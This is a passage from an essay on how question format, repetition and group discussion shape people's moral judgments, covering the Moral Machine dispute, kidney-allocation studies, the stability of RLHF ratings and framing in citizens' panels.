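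They then choose between saving 100 women and saving 100 men. The ten with a preference follow it. The other ninety have no preference, but 75 of them choose the women and 15 choose the men, close to the proportions that Erlandsson and colleagues found. The same people also answer a question with an "equal" option and divide $100 between the projects. When dividing the money, the ninety split it evenly, the six who prefer to save the women give the women's project $60, and the four who prefer to save the men give it $40.

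| Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 81 choose the women and 19 the men |
| Choice with an "equal" option | 90 say equal, 6 choose the women and 4 the men |
| Matching | On average, saving 100.4 men is as good as saving 100 women |
| Dividing $100 | On average, the women's project gets $50.20 |

A newspaper could accurately report the first result as a landslide for women and the third as near-perfect equality. The landslide depends entirely on how the ninety break the tie. If they tossed coins, the expected result would be 51 to 49 for women. If they all picked the project at the top of the page, and that was the men's, men would win 94 to 6.

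Adding one man to the second project would help show which explanation is right. If the 90 were only breaking a tie, they would all prefer to save 101 men, and the majority of 81 for the women would become a majority of 94 for the men. If the patients' sex was prominent, many of the 75 who chose the women would still do so.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known forced-choice survey about AI is the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw pairs of drawings of a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and had to choose one of the two outcomes. For example, the car might stay on course and kill a child, or swerve and kill a woman.

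The survey collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). The three dominant preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, people of higher social status, fit people and women.

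In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that some of these preferences came from the forced choice. They randomly assigned people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey, which asked about one characteristic at a time. In one version, 1,129 people had to say which group a car should kill and which it should save. In the other, 1,223 people could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did.

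Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray also point out that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias. That would not mean the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

### The designers' reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's designers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected that the new third answer mentioned only equal treatment, while the first two mentioned killing. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

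Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study, where the third answer was that the car should ignore the characteristic in question when deciding whom to save and whom to kill. Support for ignoring a person's sex remained high, at 92.6 per cent. But Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. When the characteristic was obeying the law, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

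Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 decisions, visitors could go to a page with nine sliders, one for each characteristic in the survey, and set any of them to the midpoint to show that it should not matter. The final positions for 585,531 users supported both sides to some extent:

- Clear preferences remained for saving humans, more lives, younger people and people crossing legally.
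- The midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and whether the car should swerve or stay on course. The original survey had found only weak preferences on these.
- Social status was the one clear conflict. People had tended to spare high-status characters in the drawings but put the slider at the midpoint.

These users had volunteered for an extra page, so they may not have been typical even of the website's visitors. The sliders also started at an estimate of each user's preferences from the 13 decisions, which could have pulled answers towards the original results. This possible bias makes the many midpoint answers more convincing and the remaining preferences slightly less convincing.

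The two surveys' findings about men and women may conflict less than they appear to. The original Moral Machine varied up to nine characteristics at once, and sex had only a weak influence on whom people spared. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, sex was the only difference between the groups, and 87.7 per cent saved the women. Both results would make sense if people used sex only as a tie-breaker, when nothing else separated the options. The samples and methods also differed, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

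### What "equal" means

Later research examined what people want when they ask for equal treatment. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, an instruction to ignore their sex does not determine whether it should swerve. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the vague third option with specific rules. They asked 102 people about three dilemmas, and in each one the third answer was to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was chosen over saving a particular kind of person by 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for choosing at random and 61 per cent for alternating.

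These results and Bigman and Gray's two studies show how support for ignoring a characteristic depends on the wording:

| Third answer | Ignore sex | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who dies without considering the characteristic | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific rule (average of three) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Samples differed between the rows, so the wording may not explain all of the decline. Even so, support for ignoring sex was high with every wording, while support for ignoring age fell from a large majority to a minority. The Moral Machine's sliders likewise showed a real preference for the young but not for women, and Erlandsson and colleagues found that far more people valued men and women equally than valued children and adults equally. A forced choice produced large majorities for both women and children, which hid this difference.

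People may prefer an option that neither survey offered. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) studied crashes in which a car could save either one person or many, and let people choose rules that involved chance. Across three experiments, they found robust support for giving passengers and pedestrians the same 50 per cent chance of survival. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to save the larger number, but their survey did not offer this equal-chance rule.

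### Dividing kidneys between groups

Some answer formats also require people to think about groups, while others require them to think about individuals. Colby, DeWitt and Chapman (2015), in *Grouping Promotes Equality*, asked 470 people to allocate six kidneys among 12 patients. The six patients on the left of the screen had a high chance of a successful transplant, and the six on the right had a low chance. Giving all the kidneys to the patients on the left would produce the most successful transplants.

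Some participants typed how many kidneys each group should get, while others decided patient by patient. The chance of success appeared either once above each group or under every patient's photograph. The table shows how many people gave all six kidneys to the patients with the better chance:

| How people allocated the kidneys | Chance shown above each group | Chance shown under each patient |
|---|---|---|
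| A number for each group | 40% | 55% |
| Patient by patient | 52% | 75% |

The patients and their chances were the same in all four versions, but respondents chose the most efficient allocation nearly twice as often in one version as in another. Ubel found a similar difference between groups and individuals when jurors allocated livers.

In the next two experiments, everybody decided patient by patient, and only the grouping changed. One version showed all 12 patients together, and the other used a vertical line and two headings to separate those with a high chance from those with a low chance. When the headings were the names of two hospitals, 31 per cent of people allocated the kidneys with full efficiency, compared with 39 per cent when there was one group. When the researchers removed the patients' names, ages and photographs, these figures rose to 73 and 87 per cent, so personal details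 mattered much more than the grouping.

People might have guessed that one hospital was poorer and deserved extra help. To rule this out, Colby and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 people in which the headings only repeated each group's chance of success. Grouping still lowered the share of fully efficient allocations, from 85 to 71 per cent when the better prospects were on one side of the screen and from 76 to 68 per cent when they were on the other.

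The effect looks larger in these percentages than in the number of kidneys allocated. In the last experiment, people gave an average of about 5.3 kidneys to the patients with better prospects when the patients were split into two groups, and about 5.5 when they were in one group. Most people in both versions favoured efficiency, but splitting the patients led a minority to give a kidney or two to those with worse prospects.

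Colby and colleagues suggest that people apply a simple rule of sharing equally between whatever groups they see. People who saw two groups were also more likely to say they had considered patients' personal characteristics, such as age or appearance (20 per cent against 13). But grouping reduced efficiency even when patients appeared only as numbered grey boxes, so the researchers regard these explanations as rationalisations.

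### When people would rather not decide

An "equal" option lets people say that two groups deserve the same treatment. Some people may instead want to avoid making the decision, or feel torn between considerations they can't compare. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied such cases with 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead.

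For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient. The totals were as follows:

| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | Not offered |
| Coin option | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When participants had to choose a patient, 83 per cent of votes went to the majority patient. Other participants could also vote to flip a coin. If those coin votes mean nothing and are discarded, the majority patient gets 89 per cent of the rest. If they mean that the patients are equally deserving and are split evenly, the majority patient gets 77 per cent. Neither result matches the forced vote, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations statistically. If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin votes would have gone to the majority patient under forced choice.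 Many of the people who chose the coin seem to have leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it.

The way researchers collect and count votes can change the winner. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, option X beats option Y by 10 votes to 6 in a forced choice. When the same 16 people can express indecision, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. If the undecided votes are split evenly, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

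People also seem to be undecided for different reasons. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several mathematical models of indecision using the answers of 106 people who flipped a coin at least once. The best-fitting model for 27 per cent of them was one in which people flip when the patients seem too similar. For 21 per cent, it was one in which people flip when both patients seem deserving. These classifications are rough because each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person. Other studies of kidney allocation have found that some people change their choice when the question is repeated, which also suggests that many of these decisions are close.

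Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put similar questions to nine language models from 2024 and 2025. When a coin flip was not an option, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the eight models in that comparison. When it was an option, people chose it regularly and the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Newer models may behave differently.

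The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, including coin flips. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three-quarters of the questions where the person had flipped. The test was demanding because each person had seen different pairs of patients and the models had to predict individual answers.

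When people must choose between two patients, their answers can't show that they would rather give both an equal chance. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A system that learned only from the forced answers could refuse the heavier drinker every time.

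## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Someone who answers two versions of a question differently may be reacting to the wording, or might have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers repeat the same question after a few days or weeks and measure its test-retest stability, the degree to which each person's answers match.

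Changeable answers matter most when the same people answer both versions of a question. Erlandsson and colleagues' Swedish participants, for example, chose between medical projects at least a month after matching them, and some might have changed their answers even if they had repeated the same task. When researchers instead assign the versions at random to different people, changeable answers affect both groups alike and do not create a difference on average, but they still limit how much anyone can learn from asking a question once.

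### How often answers change

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49 per cent gave a different rating and 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share who switched sides ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma.

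A person who has thought about a dilemma for a week may have good reason to change sides, and most changes made for a reason should last. To check whether they did, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round. But people who had changed a judgment once were more likely to change it again. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

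Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of their questions many more times. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave details such as how long each patient had waited and how many years of life the transplant would add. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers ran two studies and analysed only the people who had answered at least half the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

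In the larger study, people made their usual choice 99 per cent of the time for three easy pairs, where nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time for three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because nobody can score below 50 per cent. Someone who saw a pair 20 times and flipped a coin each time would score about 59 per cent on average. The results for the contested pairs imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same pair would differ about one time in five.

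### Close calls

Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes. Boerstler and colleagues excluded any session with a failed attention check. In the larger study, a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, whereas hasty clicking would have made those answers quicker. For one contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

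The amount of information does not explain much of the change in answers either. The patients in one easy pair differed in all five details, as they did in the contested pairs, yet people almost always gave the same answer when asked again.

The best predictor of whether someone changed their answer was how close the decision was for that person. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each detail about a patient, and added up the weights to give every patient a priority score. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. Among the contested pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of answers was 0.43.

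A person with settled principles could also change their answers, by breaking a tie between equally deserving patients differently each time. But close decisions also reveal the most about how a person weighs, say, waiting time against years of life. Boerstler and colleagues point out that anyone training an AI system on such choices therefore relies most on the least stable answers.

### Changed views or random variation?

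In a much larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined why answers change. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients now differed in up to eight details. Depending on the pair of patients, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, again more often when the decision was close. People who took many details into account also changed their answers more.

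Keswani and colleagues argue that these links show the changes are not just random noise. But the link with close decisions is weak evidence for this, because random variation would also produce it. If someone's sense of who deserves a kidney varies slightly from day to day, their answer will change only when the patients seem almost equally deserving.

A better test is whether people's answers differ more when the sessions are further apart. If all the variation were random, sessions a week apart would match as well as sessions a day or two apart. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for thousands of new pairs. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's views shifted. But the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so gradual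 change probably explains only a small part of the variation.

Over the sessions, people with fairly stable answers relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. Their choices would look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

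People whose answers change are also harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors for every type of person. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable people also got worse over time.

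Training cannot remove all of a model's errors in predicting people's answers. If a person asked the same question repeatedly makes their usual choice 85 per cent of the time, and nothing predicts the exceptions, even a model that has learned their views perfectly will get about 15 per cent of their answers wrong.

### Fair pay

Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about people's views on fair pay. Their 1,602 American respondents read descriptions of two workers that gave each worker's sex, age, education, parents' education, working hours and current earnings. Respondents then used a slider to divide the workers' combined earnings as they saw fit.

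The researchers told some randomly chosen respondents that one of the workers they would see was a real person, and that one respondent's choice would decide what this person earned for a month, from $500 to $5,700. The other respondents knew that all the workers were imaginary. In the five questions that everybody answered, the two groups divided the money almost the same way, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is evidence against the worry that people sound generous or egalitarian only when nothing is at stake. It is not conclusive, because each respondent had only a tiny chance of making the choice that counted.

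A week later, Hufe and Weishaar invited everyone to a second survey that mixed three of the earlier questions with new ones, and about 44 per cent took part. Across all the repeated questions, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.61, where 1 would mean a perfect match in the pattern of answers and 0 no relationship. When they calculated a correlation for each person separately, the average was 0.56. They conclude that views about fair pay are fairly stable.

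For any single question, however, the correlation was only 0.33 to 0.41. The overall figure is higher because the questions differed so much. On average, respondents who thought the workers were imaginary gave the first worker about $6,200 more than the second in one question and about $4,100 less in another. Anybody who roughly follows this pattern in both weeks will have a high correlation, even if their answer to each question changes a lot. One person's answers from the first week would probably correlate positively even with a stranger's from the second.

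The slider may also have made people look more consistent, since it started at the workers' current earnings and some people left it near there both times. Without those answers, the overall correlation falls to 0.54.

The pay study and the kidney studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Task | Time between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Rate whether to sacrifice one person for five | 6–8 days | 14% switched sides, correlation of 0.66 |
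| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Choose between two patients (contested pairs) | Up to two weeks | 86–88% of answers matched the person's usual choice |
| Keswani and colleagues | Choose between two patients | Usually up to about a week | 80–94% of answers matched the person's usual choice |
| Hufe and Weishaar | Divide pay between two workers | About a week | Correlation of 0.33–0.41 for one question and 0.61 for all of them |

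Part of the difference comes from the form of the answer. A slight change of view moves a slider answer slightly, but in a choice between two patients it either reverses the answer or has no effect. The kidney researchers also picked some pairs because people disagreed about them, while Hufe and Weishaar drew their workers at random.

The studies also measure stability differently. The kidney percentages compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, whereas the correlation for a single pay question depends on whether people who gave a worker more than others did in the first week did so again in the second. Measured by correlation, answers about pay were less stable than ratings of the life-and-death dilemmas, but this comparison is rough because correlations also depend on how much people disagree with one another.

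The pay study supports asking each person several varied questions. The answers together reveal a good deal about how that person thinks pay should depend on circumstances, but a single answer is a poor guide to how their views differ from other people's.

### Ratings that train AI models

AI developers rely on similar judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

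The few available figures suggest that these ratings can change too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the finding that close decisions are the least stable.

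In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people both rated and ranked four AI models in the same sitting, and the two methods gave the same favourite 69 per cent of the time. Broad statements of principle seemed much steadier. About two years after 530 people had described how they wanted AI to behave, they were shown their descriptions again, and 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But seeing the old description first made it easy to agree. When people had the chance to edit it, 47 per cent did, though most changes were small.

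Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's ratings and very little into checking whether the ratings express preferences. Some ratings may come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, which political scientists call non-attitudes. Others may be preferences constructed on the spot, or mistakes such as not reading the response. Only the rest are genuine preferences. Each type calls for a different remedy, and treating them all as noise around a true value would hide these differences. For example, if raters disagree because their values differ, a developer might build models that reflect several points of view, but that would be pointless if the raters had no view.

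The argument is plausible, and earlier survey research supports it, but the paper's own evidence is more limited. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical material different scores, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. They selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases cannot show how common such inconsistency is.

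Another analysis used ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. It measured consistency by how much a person's scores varied among different requests on the same theme, not by repeating questions. A rater who scored everything on a theme as very harmful could therefore look more consistent than one who carefully distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests in simulated panels of five.

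Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small wording test, which is useful only as a pilot. Fifteen people rated two pairs of similarly worded items, and the wording made a statistically significant difference for one pair but not the other.

### Why errors may not cancel out

Random errors cancel out in the average of a large group when people are as likely to err upwards as downwards. Developers and pollsters often hope for this, but errors do not cancel out in the same way when people choose between two options.

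Suppose 70 per cent of people truly prefer option A, 30 per cent prefer B, and everyone gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time. Of every 100 people, 59.5 support A and say A, while 4.5 support B but say A by mistake, so 64 per cent say A. The errors do not cancel because more A supporters than B supporters answer wrongly, and asking more people would not change this.

If the error rate is the same for everyone, researchers can correct for it:

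true share = (reported share − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

Here that gives (0.64 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 70 per cent. Equal error rates make a majority look smaller, but only unequal ones can make it look like a minority. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A but find the decision close and misreport their preference 25 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent are surer of B and misreport only 5 per cent of the time. Then 47 per cent say A, and B wins. This is a realistic danger because people change their answers most when a decision is close.

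A presentation effect works differently, by pushing people in the same direction. In the original example, the possibilities compare as follows:

| What affects the answers | Share who say A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Everyone misreports 15% of the time | 64% |
| The wording leads 15% of A's supporters to say B | 59.5% |
| The wording leads 15% of B's supporters to say A | 74.5% |

When everyone is equally likely to misreport, random error moves the result towards an even split, whereas wording can move it either way. If everyone misreports at random 15 per cent of the time, about a quarter of people will change their answer between two surveys with the same wording. Equal numbers will switch in each direction, so the share choosing A will be 64 per cent in both surveys. A researcher who changed the wording between the surveys could easily mistake this random switching for an effect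 of the wording, so the change in the share choosing A is a better guide than the number of people who switched.

Two pairs of requests in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings show the difference between individual scores changing and the average changing. One pair asked, in different words, how to find weaknesses in an app. Twenty-two per cent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Twenty-four per cent of raters scored those versions more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65.

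The changes in the app ratings look like random error, although the wording could also have pushed different people in opposite directions. Random error is less likely to explain the drop in the reactor ratings. Either the wording affected the raters, or they saw a real difference between two requests that one researcher had judged equivalent. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the data don't show how much the scores would have varied with the wording unchanged.

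## Do discussion and impartial reasoning make answers less dependent on presentation?

Most people in the experiments so far answered alone, saw one version of each question and did not have to defend their choice. Discussion could make their answers less dependent on presentation. If one person has read that 200 people will be saved and another that 400 will die, they both learn both numbers by talking to each other. People who have to explain an answer may also discover that they have no good reason for it. Lindell (2023) refers to many studies in which citizens' forums helped people understand other points of view and bring their preferences closer to their values.

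Discussion can also spread one way of seeing an issue to a whole group. Participants have usually read the same briefing and listened to the same facilitator, and the first few speakers may decide what the conversation is about. This may be one reason Ali and colleagues' discussion groups gave extreme answers more often than the people who answered online.

In another approach, the veil of ignorance, people judge a policy without knowing which group they will belong to. This is meant to stop them from favouring themselves, but wording may still affect their judgments.

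### Hearing the other wording

The political scientist James Druckman tested the effect of discussion in a 2004 experiment, using the disease problem and three others like it. Some participants read one wording and answered alone. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in a small group before answering. Members of some groups had all read the same wording, while other groups included people who had read different ones.

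The usual framing effect appeared among people who read one wording and answered alone. It largely disappeared among people who had read both wordings and among those in groups whose members had read different ones. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same wording. Encountering the other wording seems to have mattered most, and one way to encounter it was to talk to someone who had read it.

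*Deliberation and Framing* argues similarly that in politics, people can get much of the benefit of deliberation without attending a forum if they think over the competing frames and arguments that rival parties offer. A survey designer could likewise print both wordings, which costs far less than organising a meeting.

Showing people both versions may work less well for questions about fairness. In the disease problem, anyone who sees both versions can check by subtraction that they describe the same number of deaths. But if one leaflet emphasises cost and another emphasises fairness, people who read both have more to consider and must still judge how much weight each consideration deserves.

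To show that discussion reduces a presentation effect, researchers need at least two wordings, and they need to compare the gap between the answers with and without discussion. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's percentages for the disease problem and two invented results:

| | Chose the sure option, "saved" wording | Chose the sure option, "die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
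| Discussion changes opinions but not the framing effect | 62% | 12% | 50 points |
| Discussion reduces the framing effect | 62% | 52% | 10 points |

A study that used only the "saved" wording would find the same ten-point change in both invented cases. Many studies of public deliberation have this limitation because every participant answers the same questions.

### Two meetings about health priorities

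For *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) recruited 60 patients from two general practices in York. The patients met in ten groups for two sessions of about two hours each, two weeks apart. They filled in a questionnaire at the first session and answered three of its questions again at the end of the second. The moderators gave them no new information and mostly left them to talk.

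One question listed 21 characteristics and asked whether patients with each one should have higher, lower or the same priority. At first, about half of the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. By the end, many of them wanted to treat these patients like everyone else. Across all 21 characteristics, people switched to equal priority 105 times and away from it 17 times. Random changes of mind should have produced roughly equal numbers, so the shift in people's views seems to be real.

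Discussion may not have been the only cause. There was no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without attending the meetings, so two weeks of reflection could have had some of the same effect. *Does deliberation make a difference?*, which used a comparison group to study a citizens' panel on health goals, criticises earlier work for lacking rigorous tests of this kind.

The answer "the same priority" is also hard to interpret. Some people may have decided that smokers deserve equal treatment, while others may have become less certain and chosen the neutral answer. Dolan and colleagues suggest that people became reluctant to make clear-cut decisions once they saw how complicated the choices were. Other answers fit this explanation, since fewer participants at the end wanted the public to have more say and managers less.

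The study did not vary the wording of any question, so it shows that opinions changed but not that framing effects shrank. However, participants answered questions about smokers and heavy drinkers and a separate question about people who are largely responsible for their own illness. At the start, about half wanted to give smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority, but only 28 per cent wanted this for people largely responsible for their own illness. At the end, the latter figure was 35 per cent. A breakdown by smoking habit, apparently from the final questionnaire, implies that about 32 per cent then wanted lower priority for smokers and 37 per cent for heavy drinkers.

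The answers to the general question and the specific ones had therefore become much more alike, as one would expect if discussion helps people apply a principle consistently. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only 60 participants and the questions are not logically equivalent.

The people who changed their views, and the directions in which they moved, were randomly spread across the ten groups. This is some evidence that the first people to talk did not set the direction for their groups, because if they had, some groups should have moved differently from others. But the same two researchers moderated every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal any influence they had on all ten.

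The chair had a more obvious role in a related study, *Public views on health care rationing* (Cookson and Dolan, 1999), in which an academic specialist in health policy led discussions about four patients competing for treatment. The researchers told participants that the purpose was to find out which general ethical principles they supported. Knowing this could make people's reasoning more consistent, but it could also discourage anyone who doubts that a general principle can settle such cases.

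### Who writes the briefing?

Citizens' panels usually begin with background material, and whoever writes it must decide what the issue is about. The political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in a 2014 chapter that a frame is most troublesome when it dominates a debate and people stop noticing it. A citizens' panel can expose such a frame by bringing together people who see the issue differently and giving them time to question the usual description. Calvert also argued in a 2013 doctoral thesis, *Politicizing deliberative democracy*, that people in politics have strong incentives to choose their words strategically. On this view, well-designed institutions are a more realistic protection than asking speakers to be neutral.

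The argument depends on someone offering a different frame. Random selection brings in a mixture of people, but they may all have heard the issue described in the same way. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* (Blue and Dale, 2016) describes two panels in Alberta, Canada, that approached this problem in different ways. Dale was a lead facilitator of both panels, so this is an insider's account.

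In 2012, a panel of 56 Edmonton residents met for six one-day sessions to advise the city on energy and climate change. They received the city's discussion paper, which proposed a plan for moving to cleaner energy. The organisers wanted people to feel free to go beyond the plan, but the background document they added also treated climate change mainly as an issue of energy and emissions. At the end, 94 per cent of the panel supported the paper's goals and proposed actions.

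Some panellists noticed the slant. According to one facilitator, many wanted to hear more than one side of the story, and some suspected that the process served an agenda. The panel still supported the plan, although some members preferred a version that went "faster and further". Nobody ran a similar panel with a different briefing, so it is impossible to say how much of the support came from this one.

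The second panel, in 2014, brought 33 people together for one day to discuss water and climate change. Their background document described climate change in three ways: as a problem that people can solve by cutting emissions, as an issue of justice, and as a force of nature that people can do little to prevent. The organisers opened the day by asking everyone to stand near the view closest to their own. Almost two-thirds chose the solvable problem, only two people chose the force of nature, and the rest chose justice. Even so, social justice became an overarching theme of the day, which Blue and Dale attribute partly to the document and the opening exercise.

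The briefing did not fully determine what participants discussed. The document and a guest speaker both emphasised the danger of a long drought, but participants did not treat it as a main concern, perhaps because the province had flooded the previous summer.

Organisers who offer several frames still have to decide which ones to include. More sources would widen the choice, but one Edmonton facilitator pointed out that some participants already found the amount of information intimidating. A wider discussion also depends more on its facilitators. The volunteers who led the water groups had three hours of training, compared with two days in Edmonton. Some of the volunteers worried that the recommendations reflected the fixed positions of a few people instead of a careful exchange of views.

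### What happens inside the group

Larger studies suggest that a few people need not dominate a well-run discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey before and after discussing the issues in moderated groups. Discussion did not routinely make people's views more alike or more extreme, or move them towards the views of socially advantaged members. The small distortions that appeared depended on how the organisers designed the event.

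In *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities*, 519 people from underrepresented communities in Michigan took part in 47 groups with professional facilitators. Participation was well distributed, but people learned more only about health disparities, not about health research. A discussion that improves knowledge of only one part of an issue could have much the same effect as emphasis framing, even if everyone gets a chance to speak.

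Experiments on briefing materials have tended to study the conversations that follow. Kadlec and Friedman (2009), in *Beyond Debate*, compared how groups discussed Social Security, the American public pension system, after receiving material that either set out several approaches or argued for one. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) studied how learning about deliberative issue guides affected students' later discussions. Better conversations are valuable, but they are not evidence that people would reach the same conclusion from a different briefing.

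Research on opinion change has a similar gap. Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, interviewed eight of the 24 members of a Dutch forum before and after its three weekends and asked them why their opinions had changed. Researchers can use such interviews to identify arguments that people found persuasive, but they would need a second forum with different materials to learn whether other arguments would have led people to different opinions. Ársælsson and Gastil, in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025), examined differences in learning between participants. None of these studies varied the order of speakers, so the effect of speaking first is still largely unknown.

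### Choosing without knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance as a way to find fair principles for a society. People behind the veil choose principles before they know what position they will occupy, so they cannot favour their own. Rawls expected them to make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare, because someone who is equally likely to be anybody does best, on average, when the total is largest. Norton and Ariely's question about pie charts was a version of the veil, because it asked people to imagine being given a random place in society.

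Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied the idea to specific dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. People first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then judged the dilemma in its ordinary form.

In one dilemma, pushing a person off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving with the push and a one-in-six chance without it. People who had considered the dilemma this way were more likely to approve of the push. They also more often favoured the greater good in a medical dilemma, in a policy decision about driverless cars, and when choosing which of two charities would receive a real donation. Huang and colleagues found that anchoring, thinking about probabilities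 and simply taking other people's perspectives could not explain the results.

*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, applied the same method to allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, asking participants what they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older increased support for saving younger patients. The effect was largest among older participants, who opposed giving priority to the young without the exercise but supported doing so with it.

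This is good evidence that the veil can reduce self-interest. But some older people may have opposed the policy because they thought a patient's age should not matter, and the exercise would have weakened support for that principle too.

### An AI assistant for unequal players

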